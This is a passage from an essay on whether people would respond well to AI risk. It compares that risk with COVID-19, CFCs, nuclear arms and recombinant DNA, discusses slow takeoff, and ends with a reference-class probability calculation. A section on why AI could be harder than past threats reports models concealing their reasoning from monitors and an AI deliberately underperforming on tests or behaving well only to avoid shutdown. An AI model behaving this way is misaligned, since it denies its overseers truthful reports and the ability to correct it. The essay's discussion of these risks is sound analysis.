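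Matthew Barnett, who also took part in the debate, thought the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff, because the virus had been irrelevant to most people until early 2020 and then upended their lives within weeks. In a slow takeoff, he argued, AI would be doing much of the world's work before the danger peaked, and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. Another participant replied that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had given plenty of warning. Krakovna then distinguished the response in 2020, which shows how people might handle a takeoff lasting months, from their readiness beforehand, which was poor in most countries and shows how they might handle one lasting years.

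Krakovna doubted that obvious economic effects would make people worry about much stronger systems. She wrote that if every home had a robot, some people would take the robots' harmlessness as evidence that the fears were overblown. Barnett's expectation has held up fairly well so far. The heads of leading AI companies have warned of extinction, and most Americans tell pollsters they favour caution. Belief in the danger has spread further than Krakovna expected, but binding action has not kept up.

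### A strong reaction without a plan

In *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, Sammy Martin drew a more hopeful lesson. He argued that governments had planned as badly as pessimists expected, but that people reacted much more strongly than expected once the danger was plain. On 1 March 2020 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, predicted between 190 million and 760 million deaths. British government advisers doubted that people would obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than they expected. Martin named this reaction after a motto from a Terry Pratchett novel that means "we who are about to die don't want to". Stefan Schubert noted in a comment on the post that it resembles his idea of sleepwalk bias, the tendency to underestimate such reactions.

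Martin measured the reaction by the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. It starts at about 3 or 4 for COVID-19 if nobody takes precautions. In the United States it hovered around 1 for months, because people took more care when cases rose and relaxed when they fell. European lockdowns pushed it down to between 0.6 and 0.8. Going from 3 to 1 is a cut of two-thirds, and the same cut would have had very different results with other viruses:

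2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.7

8 × 1/3 ≈ 2.7

With the same reaction, an outbreak in which each infected person at first infected 2 others would have died out, while one that started at 8 would have kept spreading almost as fast as COVID-19 does when nobody takes precautions. A strong reaction therefore helps only if the danger is still small enough for it to work, and nobody chose how contagious the virus would be.

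Martin imagined a slow takeoff that followed the same course. In his scenario, warning signs grow a little every day for a couple of years, safety researchers raise the alarm, and most people ignore them. People learn little from smaller disasters. Then attitudes change suddenly and governments rush to restrict AI, either just before the crisis or just after restrictions can no longer help.

One reader thought the comparison had a serious weakness, because staying at home in March 2020 protected both the person who did it and the public. A company that stops developing AI by itself gives up its profits and remains almost as exposed to everyone else's systems. The reaction Martin described may therefore be much weaker where there is a collective action problem. Another reader expected a last-minute ban to fail within several years, because researchers would find ways to build the same systems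 with less computing power and persuasive AI would weaken the laws.

Institutions may respond faster with practice. Krakovna later wrote that governments had generally responded faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, although Britain had delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because it did not want to "cancel Christmas". This gave her some hope that small AI disasters could teach institutions to act sooner, at least against similar disasters.

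A later post, *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, draws on the whole COVID-19 pandemic to argue that people should usually expect a middling outcome. A reader asked what would happen if the middling outcome also killed everyone. The objection is sound, since a middling response to COVID-19 left almost everyone alive mainly because the virus killed only a small share of the people it infected.

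### Why AI could be harder than past threats

Unlike an asteroid, a capable AI system might hide what it was doing or work against people who tried to stop it, as rival governments did in the nuclear cases. In company tests, some models have already concealed their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Wei Dai thought a dangerous AI could easily find human allies once the subject became politically divisive. It may not need to look for them. According to Scientific American, the immediate threat is likely to come from combinations of people and machines, such as a company with a human owner that uses AI to run its operations and research. The owner would have money, lawyers and a vote, and good reasons to oppose any restriction.

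Failures of weaker systems may also reveal little about one powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In a passage quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project, they say nobody knows when an AI will realise that it has reason to seem less capable in a test than it is. A system too weak to escape could behave well only because misbehaving would get it shut down, in which case its good record would be weak evidence of how a stronger version would behave.

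Shah's view that the causes of failure will be familiar depends on how people describe them. He discussed a program trained to score points in a boat-racing video game, which learned to go round in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. People learn almost nothing about later systems if they describe this as a fault in one level of one game. Calling it proof that AI sometimes fails to benefit people covers every later danger but suggests no particular remedy. People have to find a description broad enough to apply to the next system and specific enough to act on, which health officials failed to do with SARS.

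Money is also a stronger reason to continue with AI than it was with CFCs. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, whereas AI is the main business of several companies that investors value in the hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Military advantage is another reason to continue. A government may accept that AI is dangerous and still think that a rival with better AI is the more urgent danger, which is roughly how American and Soviet leaders thought about the bomb.

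In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argues that such pressures are weaker than people assume. Governments and scientists have held back many valuable technologies for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued cloning humans or genetically altering babies, even without a global treaty, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. People also miss opportunities by accident. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

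Her examples refute the idea that people always build whatever they can. They are less reassuring about a race between countries, because cloning a person gives a country no quick advantage over its rivals. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and expanded its programme anyway.

Grace also argues that if a superintelligent machine would probably destroy whoever built it, building one is against the builder's interest, and there should be no economic pressure to do it. On that view, AI is unlike the atomic bomb, which gave its owner power. But self-interest only deters leaders who believe the machine would escape their control. A leader who thinks there is a 90% chance of controlling it may accept the remaining 10% risk in order to win.

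### Why it could be easier

Only a few companies can train the most capable models, so an agreement on AI would need far fewer participants than one on fossil fuels. Governments could also restrict those companies through their suppliers. Grace lists limits on computing power among the ways to slow AI, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. A large data centre is also harder to hide than laboratory research.

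That advantage may not last. The 1946 American plan for atomic energy was based on the belief that uranium was scarce enough to control, which prospectors soon proved wrong. China is trying hard to make its own advanced chips, and better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have. Limits on chips could still provide more time, but they would be less useful if governments waited too long to impose them.

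The warnings from AI's builders are harder to assess. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, collects several. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation. Bridge engineers generally aim to keep the chance of serious structural failure over fifty years below 1 in 100,000, a limit 10,000 times lower than the low end of Amodei's range.

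These statements make it much harder for a government to dismiss the danger as an outsider's fantasy. At Asilomar, the scientists who understood the technique best gave the warning and their colleagues stopped, whereas the AI companies' leaders have mostly continued developing AI. Elon Musk, who had called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said he came to think it was being developed whether or not he took part, and that he would "rather be a participant".

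Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this reasoning fully explains the companies' behaviour. They think people in the industry have become used to extreme risks, overestimate their own solutions, and do not feel the danger they describe. They point out that inventors have often harmed themselves. Thomas Midgley, who promoted leaded petrol, got lead poisoning from a product he insisted was safe. The psychological explanation is a guess, as they partly admit, because nobody can check what executives privately feel. But cases like Midgley's weaken the hope that AI developers will stop just because their own lives are at risk.

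### Ignored dangers and false alarms

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that history is full of catastrophic risks that people minimised or ignored. Their examples include the *Titanic* and the Chernobyl nuclear accident, where some people could not believe in the disaster even after it had begun. Leaded petrol is a closer example of a foreseen threat. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that many experts warned at a one-day American hearing in 1925 that it would harm people's health, but governments began to phase it out only in the 1970s.

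Reviewing the book in the Guardian in September 2025, David Shariatmadari replied that many predicted disasters never came. James Lewis goes further in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, calling AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, including fears of famine and overpopulation. He also cites a 2019 forecast that tens of millions would soon die in the next pandemic, and counters it by saying that COVID-19 killed 7 million over three years. That figure covers only reported deaths. *The Economist* estimates about 27 million excess deaths, so the forecast was roughly right.

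In *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (Pessimists Archive, 2023), Archie McKenzie compares Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, whose forecast of mass starvation in the 1970s failed, and asks by what date Yudkowsky would admit that he was wrong. That is a fair question for anyone who predicts doom by a certain year. But Yudkowsky and Soares mainly predict what would happen if someone built a superintelligence with anything like current methods. Their prediction would be refuted if such a superintelligence lived peaceably with people, but not merely because a date had passed.

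Scott Alexander argued in 2024, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that a single false warning is almost no evidence about AI. Everyone already knows that some warnings prove false and others come true, so another example is useful only if it comes from an unbiased sample. He admitted that his own side also relies on a single example when it cites Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power the day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Rutherford's mistake does not show that superintelligence is possible.

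The two lists of examples are also evidence on different questions, the false alarms on whether the warning about AI is true and the ignored dangers on whether people would respond if it were. Someone could accept both lists and conclude that the danger is probably exaggerated but that people would handle it badly if it were real.

### How the choice of cases changes the estimate

A small calculation shows how much depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate what will happen in a new one. Suppose that before looking at any cases, you consider every possible success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After seeing *s* adequate responses in *n* cases, Bayes' theorem gives this estimate for the next case:

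(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The estimate starts at 50%, and each case moves it up or down. The table lists ozone, recombinant DNA and the largest asteroids as successes. It lists the nuclear treaties as a failure because they did not remove the danger of war.

| Cases that count as similar to AI | Adequate responses | Estimate for AI |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 3 of 7 | 44% |
| All seven, if action had to come before visible harm | 2 of 7 | 33% |
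| Large profits or military rivalry: climate and both nuclear cases | 0 of 3 | 20% |
| Danger made by a few companies or laboratories: ozone and recombinant DNA | 2 of 2 | 75% |

The same history gives anything from 20% to 75%. If you think there is a 60% chance that AI belongs with the climate and nuclear cases and a 40% chance that it belongs with ozone and recombinant DNA, you can combine the two:

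0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 75% = 42%

Seven hand-picked cases are too few to make any of these figures a forecast. Adding one failure to the two successes in the last row would cut its estimate from 75% to 60%. The calculation is more useful for showing where people disagree. Two people who agree on every fact about the Montreal Protocol and the Baruch Plan can still have estimates for AI that differ by 55 percentage points. They would do better to argue about profits, rivalry and the number of developers than to exchange more examples.

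The estimates also assume that the danger is real. If there is a 20% chance that it is, and an inadequate response would then lead to catastrophe, the overall risk is 16% with the lowest estimate in the table and 5% with the highest:

0.2 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.16

0.2 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.05

Better institutions could therefore cut the risk by two-thirds even for someone who thinks the warning is probably a false alarm.

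### What happens to the comparison with apes

Human responses to foreseen threats have varied widely in their success. South Korea kept deaths from COVID-19 far lower than the United States did. Many of the governments that phased out CFCs have failed to control carbon dioxide. People in all these cases had the abilities that separate humans from apes, so those abilities cannot explain why some responses worked and others did not.

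Vinding offers a reason to expect such differences. He argues that the great leap in knowledge and technology came between early and modern humans, through thousands of years of shared culture, and that early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn as we do. If so, much of human foresight depends on shared knowledge, tools and institutions. People foresaw ozone depletion because they had sensitive detectors, scientific journals and chemists paid to ask where a gas ended up. A country can build up such resources or let them decline, as Britain and the United States did with their pandemic stockpiles.

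The threat from AI also differs from the one gorillas faced, because it comes from people's own work. Gorillas would have had to notice another species and fight it off, whereas people have to hold back from something that many of them want. People have done that for a few months with recombinant DNA, and for decades with CFCs once they had substitutes. They have found it much harder with fossil fuels and nuclear weapons, where stopping meant giving up wealth or power that a rival might keep.
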